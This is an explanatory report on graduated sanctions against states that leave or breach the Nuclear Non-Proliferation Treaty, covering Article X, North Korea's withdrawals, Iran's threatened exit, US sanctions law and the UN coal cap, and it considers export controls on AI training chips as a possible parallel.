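# Graduated Sanctions for Leaving Nonproliferation Treaties, and Their Use on AI Compute

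## What treaty withdrawal, sanctions and AI compute are

Graduated sanctions are penalties that increase in steps. States impose each step in response to something the target has done, and can ease it if the target changes course. Governments and the United Nations have used such penalties against countries they suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. Those cases centred on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which nearly every state has joined and any member may leave on three months' notice. Since 2022, the United States and several allies have restricted sales of the chips that companies need to train advanced artificial intelligence. Some researchers have proposed making access to those chips depend on a state's conduct, as access to nuclear technology already does.

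### The nuclear bargain

The NPT dates from 1968 and divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states. Under the articles, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, non-nuclear states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and members able to help them with equipment, materials and know-how promise to do so. The nuclear states promise not to pass weapons on, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

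The bargain also bars members from supplying a non-nuclear state with nuclear material, or with equipment made specially for processing it, unless the material comes under inspection. More generally, the UN Security Council said in Resolution 1887 of 2009, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), that a member can be sure of the treaty's benefits only if it complies with the treaty's obligations. Most of the sanctions in the nuclear cases start from this idea that benefits depend on conduct.

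The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. According to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, a standard agreement requires the agency to verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. The agency therefore looks for undeclared material as well as counting what the state declared.

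The 35 member states on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decide whether a state has broken the rules. The inspectors' role is technical, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. The agency's Director General passes their assessment to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must report the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly. VCDNP (2022), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, counted six such cases up to that year, including Libya's. Because governments cast the votes, politics affects a case from this early stage. In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Diplomats told Al-Monitor (2026) that Russia, China and Niger had voted against. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and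 Zappei, 2026) reported that this was Iran's first referral in 20 years.

A referral does not oblige the Security Council to act. The Council must decide for itself that the case threatens international peace before it can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Its five permanent members, each with a veto, are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. Two of them had just voted against referring Iran's case to the Council.

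The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a looser body of exporting countries, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. It sets guidelines but has no power to punish members that ignore them. Under its central guideline, suppliers should sell listed nuclear goods only to non-nuclear states that have put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. A state that drops its safeguards should therefore lose its foreign suppliers, perhaps including those that fuel its power stations.

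### Breaking, leaving and never joining

A state can break the NPT while remaining a member. The IAEA has found Iran in non-compliance, for example, but Iran is still a member. Its parliament has drafted bills to withdraw, but a foreign ministry spokesman has said that the country's leaders have not decided to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*, a Russian-language report. Withdrawal is a formal exit under the treaty's exit clause. North Korea is the only state to have announced one, in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. India and Pakistan tested their weapons too late to count as nuclear powers under the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so either could join only by giving up its weapons.

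A government can exploit the legal difference between breaching the NPT and leaving it. A departing state remains bound by its obligations during the three months' notice. After that, its NPT duties and its safeguards agreement both end, according to *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, Highsmith's 2023 legal analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. Highsmith adds that enriching uranium to weapons grade would not in itself violate safeguards if inspectors could monitor it, although other governments would almost certainly see it as preparation for a bomb. A state could therefore collect most of what it needs under inspection, give notice, and leave with the material and no breach on record. Leaving also does not prove that a state intends to build a bomb, as Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* notes about Iran. Governments responding to a lawful exit may have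 only the withdrawal notice and their suspicions to act on, rather than a finding of breach.

The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan for testing nuclear weapons in 1998, even though neither had joined the NPT and so neither had broken a promise under it. US law made a nuclear explosion by such a state the trigger for sanctions. Highsmith writes that the NSG later made India the sole exception to its full-safeguards rule, after heavy American lobbying. Access to nuclear technology usually comes with treaty membership, but powerful states can arrange exceptions.

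### Kinds of sanctions and what they are for

Who must obey a sanction depends on who imposes it. Security Council sanctions bind all UN members, including those friendly to the target. Allied sanctions, such as those the United States and the European Union coordinate, bind only people and companies under the participating governments' authority. Unilateral sanctions are those a single country imposes on its own.

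Sanctions also differ in breadth. A comprehensive sanction stops nearly all trade and finance with a country, as the UN embargo on Iraq did from 1990. A sectoral sanction closes off a single area such as oil, arms or banking, and a targeted one freezes the assets or blocks the travel of named people and firms. American non-proliferation law includes sanctions at most points on this scale. Highsmith lists a ban on government arms sales to countries that have seriously breached their non-proliferation commitments to the United States, and an executive order that applies to individual people and entities but never to a government as a whole. The Glenn Amendment, the law behind the 1998 sanctions, is near the comprehensive end. It exempts food and humanitarian aid, but it stops most aid, all arms sales, government credit, American bank loans to the sanctioned government and licensed exports of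 specified technology. It also commits the United States to opposing loans from international lenders.

A primary sanction forbids a country's own citizens and companies from dealing with the target. A secondary sanction threatens outsiders with penalties if they deal with the target. For example, a bank in a third country that handles payments for a sanctioned state's oil may be breaking no law where it operates, but the United States can threaten to cut it off from the dollar system. For most banks, the dollar business is worth far more than the oil business. Secondary sanctions thus extend a unilateral measure well beyond one country's borders, but they work only for a state whose currency, market or technology other countries find hard to replace.

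What a sanction should look like depends on what it is for:

- Deterrence happens before the act. The threat has to be known in advance and believable, and it has failed once the sanction comes into force.
- Coercion happens afterwards. The target is supposed to reverse course to escape the cost, so the states imposing it must be able to offer relief, meaning the suspension, waiver or ending of the sanction, and the target must believe the offer.
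- Slowing a programme means denying it parts, materials or money. This can succeed even if the target never changes its mind, but one willing alternative supplier can undo it.
- Signalling is addressed to everyone else. A mild sanction may hurt the target very little and still show other governments that the rule matters to those who impose it.

One measure rarely does all of this well. Highsmith notes that people have viewed the Glenn Amendment as a "death sentence" because it is so broad and because the president cannot waive it after a nuclear test. Those features make it a strong deterrent in theory but hard to bargain with, since a president who wanted to trade relief for concessions would first need a new act of Congress. Graduated sanctions are meant to keep some punishment in reserve while still offering some relief. The Security Council imposed its sanctions on North Korea and Iran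 incrementally.

### Training compute and the chips behind it

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs fit the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2×10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. He puts the largest training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2024. Some governments use training compute in their rules as a rough proxy for danger, because they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained.

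The need for thousands of chips follows from a division:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds available)

AI chips are processors that carry out very many multiplications at once. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training, and a well-run job might reach 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 1,600 years to do GPT-4's training. Finishing in three months would take about 6,400 chips, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32,000 over the same period. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so the developer has to join them with very fast links, and chips scattered across many small buyers are much less useful for training. A developer with half the chips can, in principle, do the same run in twice the time, so sanctions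 that cause a shortage would delay a project well before they prevented it.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The unit is convenient but inexact. A count based on arithmetic speed alone treats the H100 and Nvidia's later H200 as about equal, even though the H200 has much more memory and is better at running large trained models.

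Belfield argues that chips can be used as leverage because so few companies make them. Each of the dual-use goods (items with both civilian and military uses) on the NSG's lists has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. These companies are in the United States and its partners Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield acknowledges that his argument assumes more compute will keep producing better models. Control over chips would matter less if that stopped being true, if better algorithms let developers do the same work with far fewer chips, or if developers learned to spread training across many distant sites.

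Governments usually control exports through licences, each of which permits an exporter to send a controlled item to a particular buyer abroad. The exporter names the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. This lets them tighten or loosen trade without a new law each time. Nuclear export licensing implements international obligations. The NPT restricts what members may supply, and Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to maintain export controls on items related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Resolution 1540 does not cover AI chips, so governments that license their export do so by choice.

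### No treaty to break

Chip controls today are national measures against rivals. The United States has restricted China's access to high-end chips to keep its technological advantage, while allowing some sales under licence, including the H200, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by the American state-funded broadcaster VOA. Belfield calls the controls of October 2022 the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". That is a fair description of their effect on supply, but the controls lack half of the NPT's structure. China never promised to limit its AI training, so the controls do not punish a broken promise, and they do not specify what China could do to regain full access. Belfield's "NPT for AI", which is still only a proposal, is meant to supply the missing half by allowing only states that accept inspection to import advanced chips.

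The closest nuclear parallel to sanctions on AI compute may be the American response to the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998. The United States penalized both countries under its own law, though neither had signed the Nonproliferation Treaty. But under that law, nuclear testing was already grounds for sanctions before the tests took place.

One binding AI treaty has been written but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. Even in force, the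 convention would not suit this purpose, because it covers whether AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit training compute. The conference of its members would interpret the text and monitor its implementation but could not impose sanctions, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis.

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding that would not restrain either country's AI development and have no verification or enforcement. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had also agreed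 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

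## What sets sanctions off when a state withdraws

A state that leaves the NPT does not automatically face UN sanctions. Article X, the treaty's exit clause, requires the state to explain its decision to the Security Council but sets no penalty. Other governments must decide whether to respond, and under what law. North Korea left in January 2003, and the Council imposed its first sanctions more than three and a half years later, only after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

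### The steps in Article X

A withdrawing state must decide that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have "jeopardized the supreme ...". A government could not properly cite a trade dispute, because that would have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The state must notify every other party and the Security Council three months before leaving, and its notice must describe the events.

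The clause leaves both decisions to the withdrawing state. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, argue that the Security Council and the other parties may nevertheless judge whether its reasons are good enough. George Bunn had helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, and Roland Timerbaev for the Soviet Union. Their argument rests largely on a comparison with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. That treaty had a very similar exit clause, but a departing state had to notify only the other parties and did not have to give reasons. The American and Soviet drafters of the NPT added the requirements to notify the Security Council and to state reasons.

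Brazil objected to the additions to the withdrawal clause during the negotiations in Geneva, but the clause passed unchanged. Brazil's delegate said in 1968 that the UN Charter made the Security Council responsible for world peace and gave it no part in how states leave treaties. The American delegate answered that the Council ought to discuss any situation that could affect peace. The Soviet delegate said that the Council could do its work better if it heard the departing state's reasons directly. Egypt had gone further, arguing that states should not have absolute discretion to withdraw.

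This history is good evidence that the drafters wanted the Council to learn of a withdrawal in time to act, but weaker evidence that they wanted it to rule on a state's reasons for leaving, since neither the American nor the Soviet reply claimed such a power. At the NPT's five-yearly review conference in 2005, the United States called withdrawal a "sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev consider this position inconsistent with what American negotiators had said in the 1960s. The Council moved somewhat towards their view in Resolution 1887 of 2009 by promising to address any withdrawal notice without delay, including the events that the state cites.

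The Council can act without settling the point, because its power to impose sanctions depends on a threat to international peace, not on the state's reasons. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that the Council could on that basis delay a withdrawal, forbid it or attach conditions, and could still act after the three-month notice period ended. How good a state's reasons are might therefore not determine whether it faces sanctions. Any such decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto, and the notice period gives governments time to gather the votes.

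### North Korea's two notices

North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA's Board backed the agency's inspectors in a dispute over access. The inspectors had found evidence at Yongbyon, North Korea's declared nuclear site, that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. They asked to visit other places nearby, and North Korea refused. Its notice cited Team Spirit, an American and South Korean military exercise, and what North Korea described as the inspectors' lack of impartiality.

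Bunn and Timerbaev reject both reasons. The two armies had exercised together many times before, the exercise did not involve nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its own nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also argue that a complaint about biased inspectors did not concern the treaty's subject matter, but that seems less certain because inspection is one of the treaty's main obligations.

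The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, four of the five permanent members and most of the elected ones appeared ready to demand that it stay in the treaty and make no weapons, but China would not agree. In May the Council passed Resolution 825, which only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, but North Korea did not let them in. In June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended the notice during talks with the United States that eventually led to the 1994 Agreed Framework, which froze its plutonium programme.

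North Korea gave its second notice in January 2003, after American officials said it had admitted trying to enrich uranium. It claimed to be reviving its 1993 notice, and argued that it had to give the other parties only one more day because 89 days had passed before the suspension. It also complained that President George W. Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was planning a pre-emptive strike. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that these complaints could not support the old notice, which had not mentioned them. To rely on new events, North Korea should have started a new three-month notice period.

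Some lawyers and diplomats treated the 2003 announcement as a fresh notice, but even on that view North Korea had left the treaty by April. The other members never formally agreed on its status. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, recalls that officials at NPT conferences kept North Korea's nameplate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it would have implied that North Korea was still a member and throwing it away would have implied that the withdrawal was valid.

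China again opposed Council action and insisted on negotiations. The Council did not even order North Korea to keep to the treaty while governments considered its reasons for withdrawing. It imposed the first UN sanctions only after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006. In effect, the sanctions were a response to the test rather than the withdrawal, and they came too late to stop North Korea from getting a bomb.

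The short notice in 2003 probably made little difference to this outcome, since the Council had almost the full three months in 1993 and still could not agree on a binding demand. That time was useful for bilateral talks, though. In 2003 North Korea claimed it owed only one day's notice, which left no time for such talks before it withdrew.

### What a state keeps when it leaves

When a state's membership ends, its safeguards agreement lapses, and IAEA inspectors lose their right of access under it. Article X does not mention the reactors, fuel and know-how that other countries supplied because the state had promised not to make weapons.

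Several governments tried to close this gap before the 2005 review conference. France proposed that the Council could forbid a departing state to use what it had acquired from other states as a member, and that the state should return it to the suppliers. Germany wanted such equipment and know-how to remain under safeguards permanently. The EU's members combined the two in a common position, under which a departing state would freeze foreign-supplied facilities and materials so that it could dismantle them or send them back under IAEA supervision. The conference adopted none of these proposals because it ended without agreement on any substantive conclusions.

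Suppliers can obtain some of the same rights by contract. The United States does so through "123 agreements", which set the terms for nuclear trade with a partner country and are named after section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. Highsmith explains that these agreements let the United States demand the return of nuclear material and equipment if the partner ends its IAEA safeguards. The right extends to plutonium or enriched uranium that the partner has produced with American-supplied items. The agreements also oblige both sides to set up equivalent safeguards if IAEA safeguards no longer apply.

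In Resolution 1887, the Security Council encouraged suppliers to seek the return of nuclear exports from a state that leaves the NPT, and urged them to require permanent safeguards as a condition of sale. Ford notes that neither request was binding. He proposes that members sign a second safeguards agreement with the IAEA in advance, which would take over if they left. It would be based on an older type of safeguards that does not depend on NPT membership. Inspectors would keep a legal right of access, but a government determined to build a bomb could still expel them, as North Korea did.

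A right to recover exports also covers only what came from abroad. North Korea received training and a small research reactor from the Soviet Union, but this help began decades before North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. It copied its plutonium-producing reactor from a British design that was already public, and probably fuelled it with uranium from its own mines. Bunn and Rhinelander therefore doubt that the French proposal would have required North Korea to give up much, but the same measure could cripple the nuclear power programme of a country that imports its reactors and fuel.

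A state that leaves the treaty is still responsible for its earlier breaches. Resolution 1887 affirmed this, as France, Japan and a panel of former leaders appointed by the UN Secretary-General had urged some years before. But governments still have to decide on a penalty for those breaches. Germany wanted a stricter rule that would bar a state from withdrawing while it was violating the treaty.

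### Fixing the penalty in advance

Security Council members decide case by case whether to act. This lets them wait while diplomats negotiate, and treat a state that leaves out of fear differently from one caught cheating. But a government thinking of leaving may expect a friendly permanent member to protect it. An automatic trigger would commit governments to a penalty before anyone knew which country would face it. That should make the threat easier to believe but harder to bargain with, as with the Glenn Amendment.

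Proposals for a country-neutral rule differ in how much they would make automatic. In 2020 Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, proposed a binding Council resolution for all states. As Ford summarises it, the resolution would declare in advance that any notice of withdrawal is a threat to international peace. A narrower version would cover only a state the IAEA had already found violating its safeguards. Both versions would keep sensitive fuel facilities under safeguards after withdrawal and forbid the state to use previously inspected material for weapons.

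Goldschmidt's resolution would require a later Council decision to impose specific penalties, so a permanent member could still veto them. In 1992 the Council's members made a general declaration that the spread of nuclear weapons was a threat to international peace, but a year later they could not agree on a binding demand to North Korea. Goldschmidt's resolution would still improve on that declaration, because its inspection duties would apply without another vote.

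Bunn and Rhinelander wanted the Council to promise to examine every withdrawal and to bar states in breach of the treaty from leaving. Experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities had proposed a ban on using facilities acquired during membership to make weapons, which Bunn and Rhinelander also recommended. The experts had called for "an escalating series of measures" against any state that broke this ban. This comes close to graduated sanctions, although their statement did not specify the steps.

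In *Don't let Iran walk free from the NPT* (June 2025), Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, proposed that the UN Security Council adopt economic and nuclear-supply sanctions that would take effect automatically if a state left before correcting its safeguards violations. The state would also have to accept routine inspections until the IAEA found it in full compliance. Sokolski expected China and Russia to block the plan. In that case, he said the United States and like-minded countries should jointly announce trade restrictions, financial sanctions and diplomatic isolation in advance.

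Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, had already given up on the Council for the time being. He suggested that willing governments write mandatory sanctions into their own laws. The sanctions would apply if a state withdrew after the IAEA, the Council or the sanctioning government had found it in violation, or if the sanctioning government judged the withdrawal a security threat. This would avoid a Council veto, but the penalties would again depend on one government's judgment, and the target could still trade with countries that had no such law.

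Governments have several reasons for resisting a general rule. Ford blames Russia and China first, arguing that both tolerate proliferation when it mainly troubles the United States. Their conduct over North Korea and Iran fits that explanation, but it also fits a preference for negotiation, which China gave as its reason in 2003. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, object because they already regard the NPT as unfair for leaving five states with nuclear weapons, and they do not want to make it harder for the rest to leave. Countries that might one day want to withdraw have an obvious interest in keeping that option. Ford puts Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey in this group.

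Ford also takes seriously the principled objection that states joined a treaty with an exit clause, and that a new penalty for using it would change the terms after they had signed. He can imagine a justified withdrawal, such as by a democracy facing invasion after its alliance with the United States collapsed. Sanctions on every withdrawal would punish that country too. Limiting sanctions to states already in violation would answer much of this objection, but Ford reports that even this has not persuaded the non-aligned states.

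A neutral rule could also be awkward for the United States. Highsmith notes that if an American ally sought nuclear weapons, the president could tell the US ambassador to veto or soften UN sanctions. Automatic penalties would remove that option. Sokolski suggested raising the matter at the 2026 review conference as well as at the UN Security Council. A review conference can recommend a rule to the Council but cannot remove the permanent members' vetoes.

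### Triggers in American law

The United States already has sanctions laws that apply to every country and have triggers fixed in advance. Highsmith writes that the president must make a formal determination when reliable information shows that a trigger has occurred, and may not decline to apply the law. Most of the laws then allow a waiver. The table, based on his analysis, shows which laws would be triggered if a state left the NPT and let its safeguards lapse but took no step towards a weapon.

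| US law | What sets it off | What it stops | Does withdrawal alone trigger it? | Can the president waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn Amendment | Exploding or receiving a nuclear device, or seeking and receiving its design or components | Most aid, arms sales, government credit, bank loans to the government and some licensed exports | No | Only in cases involving designs or components |
| Symington Amendment | Transferring or receiving uranium-enrichment equipment, materials or technology | Economic and military aid | No | Yes, with assurances that the country will not acquire nuclear weapons |
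| Atomic Energy Act, section 129 | A nuclear explosion, ending or seriously violating IAEA safeguards, seriously violating a 123 agreement, or certain weapons-related work | Nuclear exports | Yes, because safeguards end | Yes |
| Foreign assistance law | Ending or seriously violating full safeguards, or seriously violating a 123 agreement | Foreign aid | Yes, because safeguards end | Yes |
| Export-Import Bank law | Ending or seriously violating safeguards or a 123 agreement, or a nuclear explosion | Government credit for American exports | Yes, because safeguards end | Yes |
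| Arms Export Control Act | Serious breach of binding non-proliferation commitments to the United States | Government arms sales and leases | Yes, on Highsmith's reading | No |

The best-known sanctions, in the Glenn Amendment, would not apply. Most of the laws that would apply are triggered when safeguards end, not when the state gives notice, so they would normally take effect after the three-month notice period. It is less clear whether the ban on arms sales would apply, because it requires a breach of commitments and a lawful withdrawal may not be one. Highsmith lists the ban among the consequences of withdrawal. His reasoning is clearest for a country with a 123 agreement, which would still be bound by a separate promise to the United States to maintain full safeguards.

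These penalties would hurt America's friends most. South Korea, for example, would have much to lose because it buys American weapons and trades with the United States in nuclear technology. Iran and North Korea receive no American arms, aid or export credit to cut off, so the laws that respond to withdrawal add almost nothing to the sanctions already in force against them.

### Iran's threat to leave

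Iran has come closer to withdrawal than any other current member, but by late November 2026 it had not given notice. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA after American and Israeli forces bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026 and voted on 9 September to report it to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran had refused inspectors access to the bombed sites and given no updated account of its nuclear material. Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes had made safe access impossible. Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral lacked a legal basis, so a new Council resolution is unlikely.

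The dispute was still unresolved on 13 November, when a confidential IAEA report cited Iran as saying that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran is thought to hold about 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

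Members of Iran's parliament have been preparing the legal steps to leave the NPT since March. On 28 March, while renewed war with the United States and Israel kept parliament from meeting, the lawmaker Malek Shariati announced a fast-track bill, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill would withdraw Iran from the treaty, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 nuclear deal and support a new agreement with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology. Shariati quoted the "extraordinary events" wording of Article X, as Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported, and the bill's supporters pointed to the attacks on nuclear sites.

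Those attacks give Iran a much stronger ground for withdrawing than North Korea had in 1993. They damaged facilities that the treaty allows Iran to operate under inspection, and they plainly concern the treaty's subject matter. If the Council judged Iran's reasons, the United States, which carried out some of the bombing, would take part as a permanent member. The Council could still find that withdrawal threatened peace, especially if Iran kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium.

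More bills followed, and in October a lawmaker put the number at ten, according to Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, in the journal *Middle East Policy*. ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی*, an Urdu-language report from an Iranian news agency, describes one that would automatically take Iran out of the treaty after an attack on its nuclear sites, without a further vote in parliament. The bill's sponsors say that lawmakers may be unable to meet after an attack, and that the threat of automatic exit should help to deter one.

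Iran's parliament cannot withdraw the country from the NPT alone. The Supreme National Security Council, which oversees major security decisions, would probably have to approve, according to Bloomberg. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reported on 1 November that the council's secretary, Mohsen Rezaei, had said Iran could leave if hostilities resumed. On 23 November, the head of parliament's national security committee said lawmakers would urgently pass one of the registered bills once the state's leaders decided to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry said the same day that the leaders had not decided.

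More sanctions may now have little effect on whether Iran leaves the NPT. Before the 2025 strikes, Iranian officials warned that Iran would leave if Washington imposed more nuclear sanctions. Later that year the UN's earlier sanctions on Iran came back into force, but Iran stayed in the treaty. Its officials now link withdrawal mainly to another attack. Mousavian argues against leaving because, if Iran left and began building a weapon, it could provoke an attack before it had a weapon to deter one.

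Losing Russia's support might be another cost, since the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave the NPT, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper.

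## How sanctions on North Korea were raised in steps

The UN sanctions against North Korea are the fullest example of penalties raised in steps. Between October 2006 and December 2017 the Security Council adopted nine main sanctions resolutions, each in response to a nuclear test or a long-range missile or rocket launch. In the early resolutions, the Council also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT. By December 2017 the Council had dropped that demand, and it mentioned a return to the NPT only as one aim of talks that had stalled years before.

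### Weapons, names and money, 2006–2013

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The resolution barred all states from selling the country heavy weapons, specified nuclear and missile equipment, and luxury goods, which matter mainly to the ruling elite. States also had to freeze the assets and block the travel of anyone a new committee of Council members named as a supporter of the weapons programmes. The asset freeze had no targets for two and a half years, because the committee did not name a company until April 2009.

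Security Council members disagreed from the start about what North Korea had to do for sanctions to be lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2006) summarises the debate. Britain said it would lift the measures if North Korea returned to the six-party talks, its negotiations with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The United States also wanted full compliance with the resolution, which meant giving up every nuclear weapon. The resolution committed the Council only to review the measures in light of North Korea's compliance. Although the Council could raise penalties in steps, it had therefore set out no steps for lowering them.

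Before the Council acted, Japan announced that it would close its ports to North Korean ships, stop all imports from the country and refuse entry to nearly all its citizens. The Council's sanctions were much narrower because China and Russia had to accept them.

After North Korea's second nuclear test, in May 2009, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874 (2009)* banned all arms exports from the country and all arms sales to it except small arms. The resolution also asked governments and lenders to make no new loans or grants to the country, except for humanitarian, development or disarmament purposes. It created the Panel of Experts, initially up to seven specialists, to investigate and report on evasion.

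In December 2012 North Korea launched a rocket that used ballistic missile technology. The Council responded in January with *Resolution 2087 (2013)*, which added four people and six organisations to the sanctions list and threatened "significant action" after any further launch or test. Three weeks later North Korea carried out its third nuclear test. In March *Resolution 2094 (2013)* required states to block any financial service that could help the weapons programmes, including cash that couriers carried across borders.

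Listing people and firms was the easiest step for governments to agree on, since it left the rest of their trade with North Korea alone. It was also easy to evade, because a listed firm could keep trading under another name or through another company. KOMID, North Korea's main arms dealer, was listed in 2009. Of the six organisations added in January 2013, one was an alias for KOMID and another was a Hong Kong company that arranged its shipments.

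Cargo inspection rules became stricter over the same years. In 2006 the Council only asked states to cooperate in inspecting cargo, and China objected even to that. In 2009 it asked them to search suspicious ships at sea, but only if the country where the ship was registered agreed. A country that refused had to send the ship to a port for inspection. Arms Control Today reported that China in particular had insisted on ruling out forcible boarding. From 2013 states had to inspect suspicious cargo on their own territory, and from 2016 they had to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea. By the end of 2017 they had to seize any ship in their ports that they had good reason to suspect of carrying banned goods. Each change gave governments less discretion, but the Council still did not authorise anyone to board a ship by force on the high seas.

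### The coal cap

By 2016 North Korea had tested four nuclear devices under sanctions aimed mostly at weapons and the people who traded in them. The Council then targeted the ordinary exports that brought in foreign currency. Coal was the most valuable, and China bought nearly all of it. In 2015 Chinese buyers paid about $1 billion for more than 17 million tonnes, according to *Recycling the Playbook* (2016), an analysis from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea.

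Resolution 2270, adopted in March 2016, banned imports of North Korean coal, iron and iron ore unless the trade was "exclusively for livelihood purposes". The Council did not define the phrase or say whose livelihood it meant. China argued that coal burned to generate energy qualified, and asked importers to sign a form declaring that their purchases were unrelated to the weapons programmes. Its imports did not fall between March and November, and in August they reached a record. American officials called the exemption a loophole, but 38 North describes it as something China had deliberately secured.

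North Korea conducted its fifth nuclear test in September 2016. After nearly three months of bargaining, mainly between the United States and China, the Council replaced the vague exemption for coal with a fixed cap. From January 2017, *Resolution 2321 (2016)* allowed North Korea to export no more than 7.5 million tonnes of coal a year or $400.9 million worth, whichever was lower, with a smaller allowance for the last month of 2016. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Coal Exports Under New UN Sanctions* put the intended cut at about 60%. The resolution also banned exports of copper, nickel, silver, zinc and statues, which North Korea had been building for foreign governments.

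At a coal price of about $53.45 a tonne, the two limits allow the same exports. If coal sold for $80, the dollar limit would apply first, and North Korea could export only about five million tonnes. At $40, the tonnage limit would apply first and hold its earnings to $300 million. North Korea's permitted income could therefore never exceed $401 million, and it would be lower if the price fell below $53.45.

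Importing states had to report their purchases within 30 days of the end of each month. UN officials would publish the totals and alert all members when imports reached 75%, 90% and 95% of either limit. At 95%, everyone had to stop buying for the year. The remaining 5% was a margin for late reports, but it was only 375,000 tonnes, or about eight days of trade at the 2015 rate. Because a monthly report could arrive several weeks after the coal did, importers buying at their old pace could pass the limit before the committee knew they were close to it.

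A cap like this is a useful graduated sanction because the Council can tighten or loosen it by changing one figure. It can cut part of a trade, threaten to cut the rest, and later offer to restore some of what it cut. Compliance is also easier to judge than under the livelihood test, because the committee needs to count tonnes instead of establishing who benefited from each sale. But Resolution 2321 did not use all of this flexibility, since the allowance would renew every January whatever North Korea did, and the text did not tie a higher cap to better behaviour.

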